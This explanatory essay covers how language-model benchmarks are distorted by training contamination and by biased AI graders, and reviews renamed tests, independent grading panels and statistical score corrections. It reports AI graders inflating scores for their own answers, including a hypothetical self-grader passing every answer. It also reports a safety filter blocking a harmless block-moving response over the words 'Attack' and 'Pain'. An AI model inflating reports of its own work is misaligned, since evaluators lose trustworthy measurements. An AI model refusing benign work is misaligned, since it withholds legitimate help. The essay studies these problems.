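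The problems are meant to test reasoning, but a model that already knows Welsh can translate a Welsh phrase without working anything out. Khouja and colleagues therefore swapped letters in the words, using rules written by hand for each problem.

Random swaps would have ruined some problems. In Turkish, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i* and *-suz* after *o* or *u*, because its vowel has to match the one before it. The rules therefore keep each pair of vowels together when exchanging it for another. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the disguised problems had the same solutions.

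The benchmark has 6,995 question parts, with up to six disguised versions of each problem. The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems, and GPT-5 had the best score on the disguised ones, 0.48. Scores fell most for widely spoken languages, by 59 points on a Japanese problem and a Finnish one. They fell by a similar amount on five problems that the Olympiad hadn't yet published, so remembered answers can't fully explain the drop. Knowledge of the languages probably explains much of it.

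In another test that supports this, Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the problems, so models could rely only on knowledge and guessing. GPT-4o scored 8% on the original versions, partly by translating directly, and 2% on the disguised ones.

Odd spelling may also make a problem harder to read, regardless of what the solver knows. To measure this, the researchers gave each of 172 people one of six fairly easy problems, in either its original or its disguised version. People scored 5.7 points lower on the disguised versions. On the same six problems, the models scored 8.6 points lower on average, but the reasoning models scored 5.8 points lower, about the same as people.

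This qualifies the main result, because on these six problems the disguise seems to have lowered reasoning models' scores little more than unfamiliar spelling would lower anyone's. But the trial had only about 14 people for each version of each problem, and it provides little evidence about the harder problems.

Models read text as tokens, and a strange spelling could also split into unhelpful ones. Khouja and colleagues tested this with Aya-23-35B by separating all the letters. Its score on the disguised problems didn't improve, which they take as evidence against this explanation. I would put little weight on this result because the model scored only 5% on those problems before the change.

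Khouja and colleagues also scored each question by a model's worst result on any version, which lowered GPT-5's score from 0.48 to 0.29. They interpret this drop as a sign of brittle reasoning. The measure itself causes some of the drop, because a solver with an independent 80% chance of getting each of six versions right has only a 26% chance of getting all six right.

### What a lower score can mean

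A drop after renaming has at least three possible causes, and each has its own control:

| Possible cause | Control | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model lost cues it had learned | A glossary that links each new word to the old one | Most of the drop disappears |
| Unfamiliar text is harder to process | The same kind of renaming on an unrelated task | The score drops there too |
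| The rewriting changed the task | People who don't know the theory take both versions | People's scores drop, or their answers change |

A definition in the test itself, such as "A morvel is a claim that still lacks support", lets any model attempt the question. A glossary entry, such as "A morvel is what ledger theory calls an open debt", also lets Model A use what it learned about open debts. If the glossary entry restores the score, the unfamiliar word itself didn't cause the drop. The appendix to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) includes a prompt for a related check, in which a model translates Mystery Blocksworld back into ordinary Blocksworld.

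Suppose Model A falls from 80 to 65 on the renamed ledger benchmark. On questions about bus timetables, with invented words for "stop" and "transfer", it falls from 78 to 72. The estimate is then:

drop specific to the theory's words = 15 − 6 = 9 points

The estimate assumes that invented words disrupt both tasks equally. It may be a little low, because the model also lost some familiar cues in the timetable questions. Running both tests on a model that has never read about ledger theory would be a useful check, since that model's specific drop should be near zero.

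People may do worse on the rewritten questions because the rewriting broke them, or only because the new words are tiring to read, as one of the medallists suggested about the disguised spelling. Asking people to explain their answers would help distinguish these causes.

A rewritten test can change the task in ways its designers didn't intend. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* reproduces a Gemini 1.5 Pro response to Mystery Blocksworld that was stopped by a safety filter and rated medium for dangerous content. The prompt was about moving blocks, but it included the words "Attack" and "Pain". Neutral invented words avoid this problem.

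If the score doesn't drop, the model probably didn't depend on the old words, but it may still have recognised the test. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight renamed puzzles from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban. Recognition doesn't seem to have helped it much, since it failed 7 of the 104 problems it had solved before the renaming in those four puzzles, and 7 of 141 in the four it never identified.

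### Keeping a concept out of training

Renaming a theory's terms does not hide its ideas, so a stricter test would use a model that was never trained on those ideas. The best-known proposals of this kind concern machine consciousness, which is hard to test for because a model trained on human writing can talk fluently about inner experience whether or not it has any.

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner presented their AI Consciousness Test in Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?* Nautilus' *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem* explains its two steps. The developers first keep the AI from learning about human consciousness and ideas that derive from it, such as souls, ghosts and reincarnation, and then see whether it can grasp those ideas anyway. Daily Nous' *Patent Pending for Philosopher and Astrophysicist-Designed Artificial Consciousness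 Test* describes a series of increasingly demanding conversations with a "boxed in" AI, one cut off from the outside world.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested a similar test, quoted in *Ilya Sutskever's test for AI consciousness*. The AI would train only on mundane material, such as objects and moving from place to place. He would find it convincing if the AI could still talk about consciousness in a way that people recognised. In STVP's *A Test for AI Consciousness* (2024), he says the experiment isn't possible yet and may have to wait for systems that learn quickly from less data.

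The isolation determines how strongly a pass supports the conclusion that a model is conscious. *Probing for Qualia in AI systems* (Rivelli, 2025) outlines a Bayesian version of such a test, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a web-trained model talks convincingly about experience 95% of the time, whether or not it is conscious. Its talk is then no evidence either way. Now suppose an isolated model would do so 30% of the time if it were conscious and 1% of the time if it weren't. A pass would then be 30 times as likely from a conscious model as from one that isn't.

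A 10% chance that the relevant texts leaked into training makes a pass much weaker evidence. If either model would pass 95% of the time after a leak, the overall chances of passing become 36.5% and 10.4%, and the ratio between them falls from 30 to about 3.5.

Keeping that risk low is hard with text from the web. Deleting every page that contains "consciousness" would still leave novels, diaries and descriptions of dreams. *Pretraining an LLM without mentions of consciousness* reports on an attempt that had reached models of about 3 billion parameters, with larger ones planned. After about a month of work on the filters, catching everything was proving "quite difficult". One worry was that critics might search the published data after a positive result and find a document that the filters had missed. Ordinary filters also missed most of the near-copies that Spiesberger and colleagues found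 in Olmo 3's training data, although near-copies are much easier to define than mentions of consciousness.

Stricter filtering creates another problem, because a model that has never read about thoughts or feelings may lack the words to discuss them. Failing the test would then be weak evidence that the model isn't conscious. *Ilya Sutskever's test for AI consciousness* similarly says that passing would be strong evidence of consciousness, but that a model could be conscious without passing.

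Even with perfect isolation, the test wouldn't persuade everyone. In *Is Anyone Home?*, a reply to Schneider and Turner's article of the same title, Bishop (2018) calls their test purely behavioural and doubts that computation can produce consciousness. Nautilus questions who the test is for, since it could persuade only someone who distrusts ordinary conversation as evidence but would accept this narrower kind.

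For most benchmarks, withholding the concept would be excessive. A developer could probably remove the few texts that mention ledger theory, but not every text that teaches a reader to look for unsupported claims. Removing all of those would also take away much of what a model needs to reason carefully, the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

### Giving every model the same preparation

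The opposite remedy is to expose every model equally and then compare them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this on two benchmarks, and it removed most of the newer models' lead. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt extended the method to 24 benchmarks and 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, 1,464 copies in all, and then tested each copy on that benchmark's test questions.

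To see whether this made the results more consistent, they compared how different benchmarks ranked the models, using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average τ between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after the extra training, and τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before the training and 88% of the time after it.

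The extra training seems to have revealed existing differences between the models rather than made the models alike. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the base models predicted new text from 2025 before any extra training, and the resulting ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings afterwards (average τ of 0.78). The agreement was weaker, at 0.51, for models that developers had already trained to follow instructions.

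Consistent rankings may still be invalid. The largest models in the study are 200 times the size of the smallest, so the rankings may agree mainly because they reflect scale. Most of the tests are multiple choice. The researchers also left out six benchmarks on which the extra training had odd effects, for example failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, so the method may work less well in general than it did on the 24 they kept.

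Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has practical limits. It costs more, many benchmarks no longer come with training questions, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to train their models. The abstract on Zhang and colleagues' institute page recommends the method as a default part of benchmarking, while the conference paper presents it as an addition to ordinary testing.

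Equal training suits a developer who is choosing a model to adapt to a particular job, because it compares the models after training. It doesn't show how well a model works as released. On the ledger benchmark, equal training would make the comparison between Model A and its rivals fairer, but it could also teach every model to write "closing balance", which might make all the scores less accurate even if the ranking improved.

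A renamed test is better for judging a single model's level of ability. It also works with closed models, because the evaluator only has to change the prompts and the rubric. It is often closer to actual use, since few people will phrase their questions in the terms of ledger theory.

### How renamed tests wear out

Once an evaluator publishes a renamed test, the new words can enter training data too. Mystery Blocksworld's vocabulary has been public since 2023. To check whether this had helped o1-preview, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* tested the model on a new version with random strings, and its score fell from 52.8% to 37.3%. The cause of the drop is uncertain. The model may have seen the older version, but the new one also used a different prompt format, and random strings may be harder to handle than English words.

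Generating new names for every round of testing and keeping them private until the round is over would help. LingOly-TOO's rules make this fairly easy, because they can produce more spellings of the same problems. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning, uses LingOly-TOO to reduce the benefit of memorisation. It gives every disguised version the same estimated human solving time as the original, although the trial with 172 people suggests that the disguise makes the problems slightly harder.

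A model can still recognize a problem's structure after its terms are renamed, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with Sokoban. Developers could also train models on many renamed tests, which might teach the models to handle unfamiliar terms in general or only to recognize renamed tests. A benchmark meant to last needs new problems as well as new words, and people have to check each new set.

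## Independent graders and corrections to scores

Renaming a benchmark's terms doesn't change who grades the answers. A more independent grader would help, though different degrees of independence remove different parts of the bias.

### Degrees of independence

| Grader | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the tested model | Some random variation, if several copies vote | Self-preference, leniency, vocabulary halo |
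| Another model from the same family | Part of the preference for the model's own text | Preference for relatives, shared mistakes, vocabulary halo |
| Another developer's model | Most self-preference and family preference | Mistakes common to many models, vocabulary halo |
| People | Mistakes that only models make | Leniency, personal stakes, vocabulary halo |
| A program check | All judgment of style | Errors in the tests or the answer key |

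A second copy of Model A is hardly independent, because it will tend to accept the same weak arguments. Another model from the same family is only slightly better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used two tiers of one model family for all its agents and graders, and acknowledges that its results can't separate that family's faults from those of model grading in general. People scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality cases. A model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39, so most of the agreement figures compare one model's verdicts with another's.

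Using a grader from another developer removes much more of the bias than using a different model from the same developer, but it doesn't guarantee independence. If the model being tested was trained on the grader's outputs, the grader may give higher scores to answers with the habits it passed on, as in the preference leakage experiments.

The vocabulary halo can persist whichever model is used, because all developers have the same access to texts on ledger theory and every grader gets the same rubric. A program check can also reward impressive wording unless it tests the substance, which O'Hare's name-matching program didn't always do.

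### Panels of graders

In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues proposed replacing a single large grader with a panel of smaller models from different families. They report that across six datasets the panel outperformed the single large grader, showed less bias towards its own members and cost less than a seventh as much.

A panel of graders reduces self-scoring bias partly because each grader has less weight. If one of five graders scores its own answers 10 points too high, their average score rises by only 2 points. When the panel votes on a yes/no criterion, that grader's vote decides the result only if the other four split evenly. But if four of the five developers being compared each have a model with this bias on the panel, the fifth has a 2-point disadvantage.

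Pombal and colleagues tested a panel made up of the largest grader from each of five families on IFEval, the benchmark of simple instructions. The panel's majority verdicts were at least as accurate as each member's own verdicts and showed less self-preference, though some remained. IFEval is a weak test of this remedy because few graders showed a clear bias on it when grading alone. The researchers also found that including good graders mattered more than including many families, so adding a weak model for diversity may make the panel worse.

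Discarding criteria on which graders often disagreed also reduced self-preference. But this could leave a benchmark with only its easier criteria, and it would do little to reduce a vocabulary halo that all the graders share.

In the Layered-VQA study, Sai Teja and colleagues compared the verdicts of eleven graders with human verdicts on 400 conversations. The graders' majority verdict matched the human one 96.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the best single grader. The graders had been given the correct answers, which made their task much easier than judging an essay or a piece of advice.

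Eleven graders who made independent mistakes should have done even better. If each were right 85% of the time, the majority would be wrong about once in 400 conversations. Either the graders make many of the same mistakes, which is plausible because eight of them are Qwen models, or the people were wrong in some of the 16 disagreements.

A grader with high agreement can also give inaccurate scores. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a grader with agreement rate r can still move a model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. At 96% agreement, one model could gain 4 points while another loses 4, so the grader could reverse any gap smaller than 8 points. In this worst case, every mistake on one model's answers raises its score and every mistake on the other's lowers it. Self-preference makes mistakes more likely to follow this pattern.

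A panel's scores can also be consistently too high or too low even when its members agree. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) needed more than 10,000 scores for ten models' diagnoses, too many for its medical experts to provide, so it used a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. It hid from the panel which model had produced each answer. The three graders agreed closely but were consistently stricter than the experts. The study could correct for this because it had 300 expert scores for comparison.

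### Keeping relatives off the panel

In *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), models write a benchmark, answer it and grade one another. The framework bars models from grading answers from their own family, which would rule out direct self-preference and family preference.

When models can't grade themselves, each is scored by a different panel, so differences in the graders' leniency can distort the comparison. Suppose models A, B and C all deserve 70. As graders, A takes off 6 points, B adds 6 and C is accurate. If each model's score is the average of the other two models' grades, A gets 73 and B gets 67. The evaluator has to estimate each grader's leniency on a shared set of answers and subtract it, or use a panel unrelated to any of the tested models.

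It is also unclear how strictly the experiments followed the rule. The paper lists GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo both as tested models and as members of the panel in its main bias study. Its basic formula averages over the whole panel, so the rule held only if the researchers left out those two graders' verdicts on OpenAI's models.

Apartsin and Aperstein report a correlation of 0.86 between the panel's scores and objective correctness on tasks with known answers. They also propose weighting graders without human labels, based on how much each grader agrees with the rest. This should reduce the influence of a grader that answers at random. But if the phrase "closing balance" misleads most of the panel, the method will also reduce the influence of a grader that isn't misled.

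### Hiding who wrote the answer

Removing the author's name from an answer doesn't help if the grader can recognise the style. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to disguise the style. They had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their choices. Each model then compared its own answer with another model's. Mahbub and Feng focused on cases where the grader's answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

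Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, replaced two words in each grader's answer with synonyms. The graders then recognised their own answers less often and chose the rival's correct answer more often. Restyling programs without changing their behaviour had a similar effect in a smaller coding test with two graders.

To check whether the replacement words simply made the answers worse, Mahbub and Feng had the same models grade altered answers in pairs where neither answer was their own. The changes affected those verdicts much less, and people who compared 500 examples judged the original and altered versions equal in quality. This is fairly good evidence that familiar wording contributes to self-preference.

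A full paraphrase had the opposite effect, increasing both self-recognition and self-preference. Mahbub and Feng had each grader rewrite the rival's answer in the grader's own style, expecting this to make the two answers hard to tell apart. They conclude that once the styles matched, the graders chose the answer they agreed with. The rewriting may also have contributed, because a grader that judges an answer wrong could weaken its argument while paraphrasing it. Having an unrelated model rewrite both answers would help separate the two explanations.

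Neither kind of disguise is designed to remove a vocabulary halo. The synonym method did not replace words that appeared in the question, so "open debt" would remain whenever a ledger question used it.

### Adjusting scores without human labels

Some researchers adjust the scores themselves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, start with Elo ratings, the system chess players use. After each comparison, a model's rating changes as follows:

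new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much one comparison counts. The method replaces the fixed K with one that a small neural network chooses for each comparison. The network also replaces the win or loss with a number between 0 and 1. Its inputs are how similar the two answers are to each other and to the grader's own answer. It needs no human labels because it is trained to bring each grader's ratings closer to the average of all the graders.

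On 100 new prompts, the spread between graders' ratings of a model fell by 38% to 76%, depending on the model. The average correlation between a grader's ratings and human ratings also rose from 0.65 to 0.81, which is better evidence for the method because reducing the spread is close to what it trains for. However, anyone who can run all the graders could average their ratings, so the fairest test would compare the method with that average.

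Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by most graders would become the target for all of them, and that the best graders may lose some accuracy. On the ledger benchmark, graders that had not rewarded the theory's vocabulary could learn to do so.

An evaluator who suspects that a feature, such as length or the number of ledger terms, is biasing scores could subtract its effect. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that this can backfire. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better (a correlation of 0.79), and correcting for length made it harder to find the best ones. The correction helped on another test, where length was unrelated to quality. Similarly, if studying ledger theory taught Model A to reason better, subtracting points for every "open debt" would remove some of the credit it had earned. The evaluator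 can't determine which case applies from the scores alone.

### People as graders

Human verdicts can provide that missing information, but it matters who gives them. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organisation RAND compared model graders with a small group of non-experts on essays and biology answers that experts had already scored. The best model grader was at least as accurate as the non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Replacing a model grader with non-experts may therefore make the grading more independent but no more accurate. The researchers advise benchmark developers to check their graders against experts in the subject.

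Experts are expensive and hard to recruit again. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, notes that a different group of experts would produce different numbers, and that newer models become harder to add as the original experts become unavailable.

Experts also disagree. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Both figures can describe the same results. If each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and only 125 are the same, each rejects half of the papers the other accepted, and they disagree on 250 papers, a quarter of the total.

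People may be susceptible to jargon too, since the trained essay raters in Sunkavalli's audit showed about as much general halo effect as the models. A direct test would be to slip İşcan's label-only answer and a plain-English answer of the same quality into a batch for people to grade.

For the ledger benchmark, the best graders would be experts in reasoning with no attachment to ledger theory. A ledger theorist might spot an empty "counter-entry" more quickly, but might also mark down a good answer that never uses the term. Hiding who wrote each answer wouldn't solve this, because the grader's preference is for the theory, not for a particular model.

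### Two papers graded by outside experts

Kirgis and colleagues used unusually well-informed graders. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use to produce a paper. The authors of the original submissions then reviewed the agents' papers:

| | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN |
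|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

Both were clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers found that the papers' conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. Someone judging mainly by whether a paper had the usual parts and technical language could have missed this.

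The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both possible biases. The 3 for originality suggests that the reviewers didn't just mark everything down, but reviewers who had no stake in the questions and didn't know who had written each paper would give stronger evidence. The study also covers only two papers, so it gives little evidence of how often agents would fail, and newer models may do better.

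The agents had AI review their drafts, including a subagent, and this self-review never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. It also raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. This is encouraging, but an AI reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. Having it review the original authors' papers as well would have shown whether it could recognise better work.

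### Correcting a score with a human-graded sample

Evaluators don't have to choose between a few careful human verdicts and thousands of cheap ones from a model. They can have people grade a random sample of the answers, measure the model grader's average error on that sample, and correct the full score:

corrected mean = model-graded mean + average (human − model) on the sample

Suppose a model grader gives Model A a score of 0.80 on 1,000 answers. People also grade a random 100 of these answers. On those 100, the model grader's average is 0.82 and the human average is 0.73. The corrected score is 0.80 + (0.73 − 0.82) = 0.71.

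This method, called prediction-powered inference, corrects for leniency, self-preference and extra credit for benchmark vocabulary at once, without anyone having to identify them. It can't correct errors that the human graders share. If they are also impressed by the term "closing balance", the extra points for it remain in the corrected score.

The correction has its own uncertainty. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance for yes/no verdicts, and its square root is the standard error:

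standard error = √[(variance of the model's verdicts) / N + (variance of human − model) / n]

Here N is the number of answers the model graded and n is the number people graded. The averages alone don't determine the second variance, which also depends on how often the verdicts differ. Suppose that in the sample of 100, the model passed 12 answers that people failed and failed 3 that people passed. The variance of the differences is then 0.15 − 0.09² = 0.142, and the standard error is:

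√(0.16 / 1,000 + 0.142 / 100) ≈ 0.040

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.79, so the original 0.80 was probably too high. (The formula treats the two sets of answers as separate. Because the 100 are among the 1,000 here, the exact standard error is slightly smaller, at 0.039.)

Almost all the uncertainty comes from the human sample, so having the model grade a million answers would barely narrow the interval. The 100 human verdicts alone would have given an estimate of 0.73 with a standard error of 0.044, so adding the model's 1,000 verdicts improved the precision only a little.

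A poor grader can make the estimate less precise than the human sample alone. A refinement called PPI++ guards against this by giving the model's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1, based on how well they track human verdicts. With the best weight, the standard error in this example would fall to about 0.037.

Very small human samples are risky. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for such corrections, requires at least 15 human-graded items to run the analysis. That isn't a recommended sample size, and in the ledger example it would leave a margin of about 19 points either way. In the paper's simulations, tests on corrected scores produced false positives at the expected rate, while tests on uncorrected scores often found differences that weren't there.

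A different correction estimates how often the grader passes good answers and how often it fails bad ones. In the example, these rates are 70 out of 73 and 15 out of 27, which give a corrected score of about 0.69. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that its correction can remain unbiased when the human-graded sample has a different proportion of good answers than the full test, provided the grader's error rates are the same in both.

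Those rates have to be measured separately for each tested model, because a grader with self-preference bias passes more of its own failed answers than of other models'. This requires people to grade a sample of answers from each model.

### How many human labels a grader can save

Dorner and colleagues asked how much human grading this kind of correction can save. They treat each verdict as yes or no and compare two quantities. One is b, the share of answers that the tested model really gets right. The other is the agreement rate, the share of answers on which the grader's verdict is correct. Their theorem says:

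if 0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

Here ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the correct ones. They also prove that no unbiased correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). If the grader is no more accurate than the tested model, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the correction can at best halve the number of labels.

The theorem's condition holds when a grader is correct no more often than one that passes every answer, which would be correct on a share b of the answers. Suppose Model A gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a grader catches all 100 failures but also wrongly fails 100 good answers. The grader is correct 90% of the time, the same as if it had passed every answer, and only half of the answers it fails are really wrong. Its ρ² is 0.44, so combining its verdicts with 100 human labels could give at most the precision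 of 180 human labels.

The lower bound of 0.5 excludes graders that are usually wrong, because an evaluator could learn a lot by reversing their verdicts. The theorem as stated also excludes models that get fewer than half the answers right. But swapping "right" and "wrong" throughout the argument gives the same limit for those models, if the grader is correct no more often than one that marks every answer wrong.

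Whether the condition holds depends mostly on whether grading is as hard as answering, and often it is easier. In Layered-VQA, the weakest model answered only 41% of the ordinary questions correctly, while the best single grader, which had the correct answers, matched people's verdicts 92.5% of the time. Dorner and colleagues say that larger reductions in human labels are possible when grading is much easier than answering. In a more general version of their result, a grader that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could reduce the number of human labels needed to a quarter.

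The saving can still be small when the condition isn't met. In the example of 100 human-graded answers, the grader was correct on 85% and Model A on 73%, so the theorem sets no limit. But ρ² is only 0.35, so the human labels could replace at most about 1.5 times as many.

The theorem also assumes that the evaluator samples answers at random and estimates the grader's bias separately for each model. Dividing the questions into groups and sampling from each might do somewhat better, but in the paper's tests it rarely more than doubled the value of the labels. Assuming that the bias is the same for every model would save more labels but reintroduce self-preference.

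In experiments on MMLU's exam questions, the factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These graders used their own answers as the key, which suits a test of the theorem but is cruder than grading an explanation against a rubric. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 chose between chatbot replies and experts supplied the correct verdicts, the factor came close to 2 for some models but never exceeded it. When Dorner and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 405B's yes/no verdicts with the probabilities it gave each answer, the savings grew, but the limit of 2 still held for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

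Self-grading may not reduce the amount of human grading needed. A model that checks its answers against its own solutions may pass every one, scoring itself 1.00 on both the full test and a sample that people also grade. If people give the sample 0.73, the corrected score is 1.00 + (0.73 − 1.00) = 0.73, the same as the human score alone.

Estimating a score of about 73% to within 3 points either way takes roughly 840 human verdicts. Even if a grader halves that number, which is the best case the theorem allows, the evaluator still needs 420 verdicts, and a new set for every model.

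## Separating the two biases in one experiment

A human-graded sample can correct Model A's score without showing which bias raised it. To find that out, the ledger group would have to change the wording and the grader separately, and compare Model A with a copy that was never exposed to ledger theory.

### The design

The group starts with two identical copies of a model. It trains one on ledger theory (the exposed model) and the other, its twin, on the same amount of unrelated text. Both answer the ledger benchmark in its original wording and again in held-out wording. Each model grades its own answers, and an independent grader also grades them without knowing who wrote them. In this invented example, the average scores are:

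| | Original wording, self-graded | Original wording, independent grader | Held-out wording, self-graded | Held-out wording, independent grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed model | 82 | 74 | 70 | 65 |
| Twin | 66 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Exposed model's lead | 16 | 12 | 8 | 5 |

Researchers have already trained twins like these to study leaked test questions. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) used five pairs of small models, each with 160 million parameters. The two models in each pair had the same starting point, background text and number of training steps, but only one was trained on the test questions. Several pairs are necessary because two training runs can differ by chance.

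### Splitting the 16-point lead

Switching from self-grading to the independent grader cuts the exposed model's lead from 16 points to 12, and switching to held-out wording as well cuts it to 5. In this order, the grader accounts for 4 points and the wording for 7. But changing the wording first cuts the lead from 16 to 8, and then changing the grader cuts it to 5, so the wording accounts for 8 points and the grader for 3.

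Neither order is more correct. They disagree about one point, which appears only when self-grading and the familiar wording occur together:

interaction = (16 − 12) − (8 − 5) = 1

This point may come from the overlap between the two biases, if the exposed model gives its own answers extra credit for ledger terms.

The remaining 5 points could be a real improvement in reasoning, but there are other explanations. The held-out rubric has the same four criteria in different words, so the exposed model may have learned to meet them without getting better at judging an argument. The independent grader may also give higher scores to its style. Or the twin's training text may have been poor preparation, in which case any training on argumentative prose might have produced the same lead.

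The group could test that last explanation by training a third copy on a different theory of reasoning. To test the others, it could give the models problems that are unrelated to the rubric and have checkable answers. If the exposed model still scored higher, the case that it reasons better would be much stronger.

Some of the 7 points lost when the wording is replaced may be deserved too. If the phrase "open debt" prompts the model to look for unsupported claims, replacing it removes useful help as well as a source of unearned points.

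### Why each model must grade the other

On the original wording, the exposed model scores its own answers 8 points higher than the independent grader does, while the twin scores its own 4 points higher. Some of that difference may be leniency, which can vary with ability. When twelve models graded one another in *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), those with higher-scoring answers tended to be stricter graders (a correlation of −0.685).

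To check, each model has to grade the other. Suppose the exposed model gives the twin's answers 67, compared with 62 from the independent grader. It is then 5 points too generous to answers it didn't write, so only 3 of the 8 extra points are self-preference. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests, uses the same calculation:

self-preference = (own score − other's score, from the model) − (the same gap, from other graders)

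The exposed model's self-preference is (82 − 67) − (74 − 62) = 3. If the twin gives the exposed model's answers 77, the twin's self-preference is (66 − 77) − (62 − 74) = 1. Self-grading widened the exposed model's lead by 4 points, 2 from the difference in leniency and 2 from the difference in self-preference.

The independent grader is still necessary because, if the two models had only each other's verdicts for comparison, the formula would give 4 for both, which is the sum of their self-preferences. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) has a real table of this kind. GPT-5.6 Luna graders gave Luna's answers 0.874 and Sonnet 5's answers 0.886, while Sonnet 5 graders gave Luna's answers 0.861 and Sonnet 5's answers 0.864. The combined self-preference is −0.009, which is close to zero, but a positive bias in one model could be cancelling a negative bias in the other. According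 to the paper, self-preference can't be separated from model identity when there is only one model per family.

The exposed model may also favour its twin's answers, because the two are so closely related. In *K-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its sibling Luna second of nine models, while the other two graders ranked it fourth. The benchmark's design couldn't show whether this was family preference or a real difference in judgment. If the exposed model favours its twin, the calculation will count that as leniency and underestimate self-preference. Having both models grade some answers from unrelated models would help separate the two effects.

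### The matching regression

A regression can estimate all of these differences at once. Let E be 1 for the exposed model, W be 1 for the original wording and S be 1 for self-grading, with each being 0 otherwise:

score = β₀ + β₁E + β₂W + β₃S + β₄EW + β₅ES + β₆WS + β₇EWS + question effect + error

| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | 60 | The twin's score with held-out wording and the independent grader |
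| β₁ | 5 | The exposed model's lead under those conditions |
| β₂ | 2 | Points the original wording adds for the twin, with the independent grader |
| β₃ | 2 | Points self-grading adds for the twin, with held-out wording |
| β₄ | 7 | Further points the original wording adds for the exposed model |
| β₅ | 3 | Further points self-grading adds for the exposed model |
| β₆ | 2 | Increase in the twin's self-grading gain when the wording is original |
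| β₇ | 1 | How much larger that increase is for the exposed model |

The 16-point lead is β₁ + β₄ + β₅ + β₇. The question effect allows for some questions being harder than others.

The coefficients depend on how the analyst codes the conditions. If each variable is −0.5 or 0.5 instead of 0 or 1, β₁ becomes the average lead over all four conditions, 10.25 points. β₄ and β₅ become 7.5 and 3.5, each the average of the values from the two orders of subtraction, and β₇ stays at 1. If a report gives "the effect of exposure" without the coding, the figure could be either 5 points or 10.

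S still combines a grader's leniency with its preference for its own answers. Once the models have graded each other, the analyst can separate the two by replacing S with a leniency term for each grader and an "own answer" term for each model, and letting both terms vary with the wording.

### The "Skewed Score" framework

The UK AI Security Institute's "Skewed Score" framework puts the properties of the grader and the answer into one statistical model and reports the uncertainty of each effect. Dubois and colleagues begin with the problem that marks from 1 to 10 are ordered categories, and the step from 5 to 6 may be larger than the step from 9 to 10. Their model therefore places each answer on a continuous hidden scale, which nine cutpoints divide into the ten marks. An answer that falls between the third and fourth cutpoints, for example, gets a 4. The data determine where the cutpoints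 lie. An answer's position is:

position = baseline + grader effect + model effect + effect of this grader with this model

The method is Bayesian. It starts from the assumption that each effect is probably modest, updates that assumption with the observed scores, and returns a range of plausible values with their probabilities. According to the UK AI Security Institute, giving a range instead of a single number is useful when data are noisy or limited.

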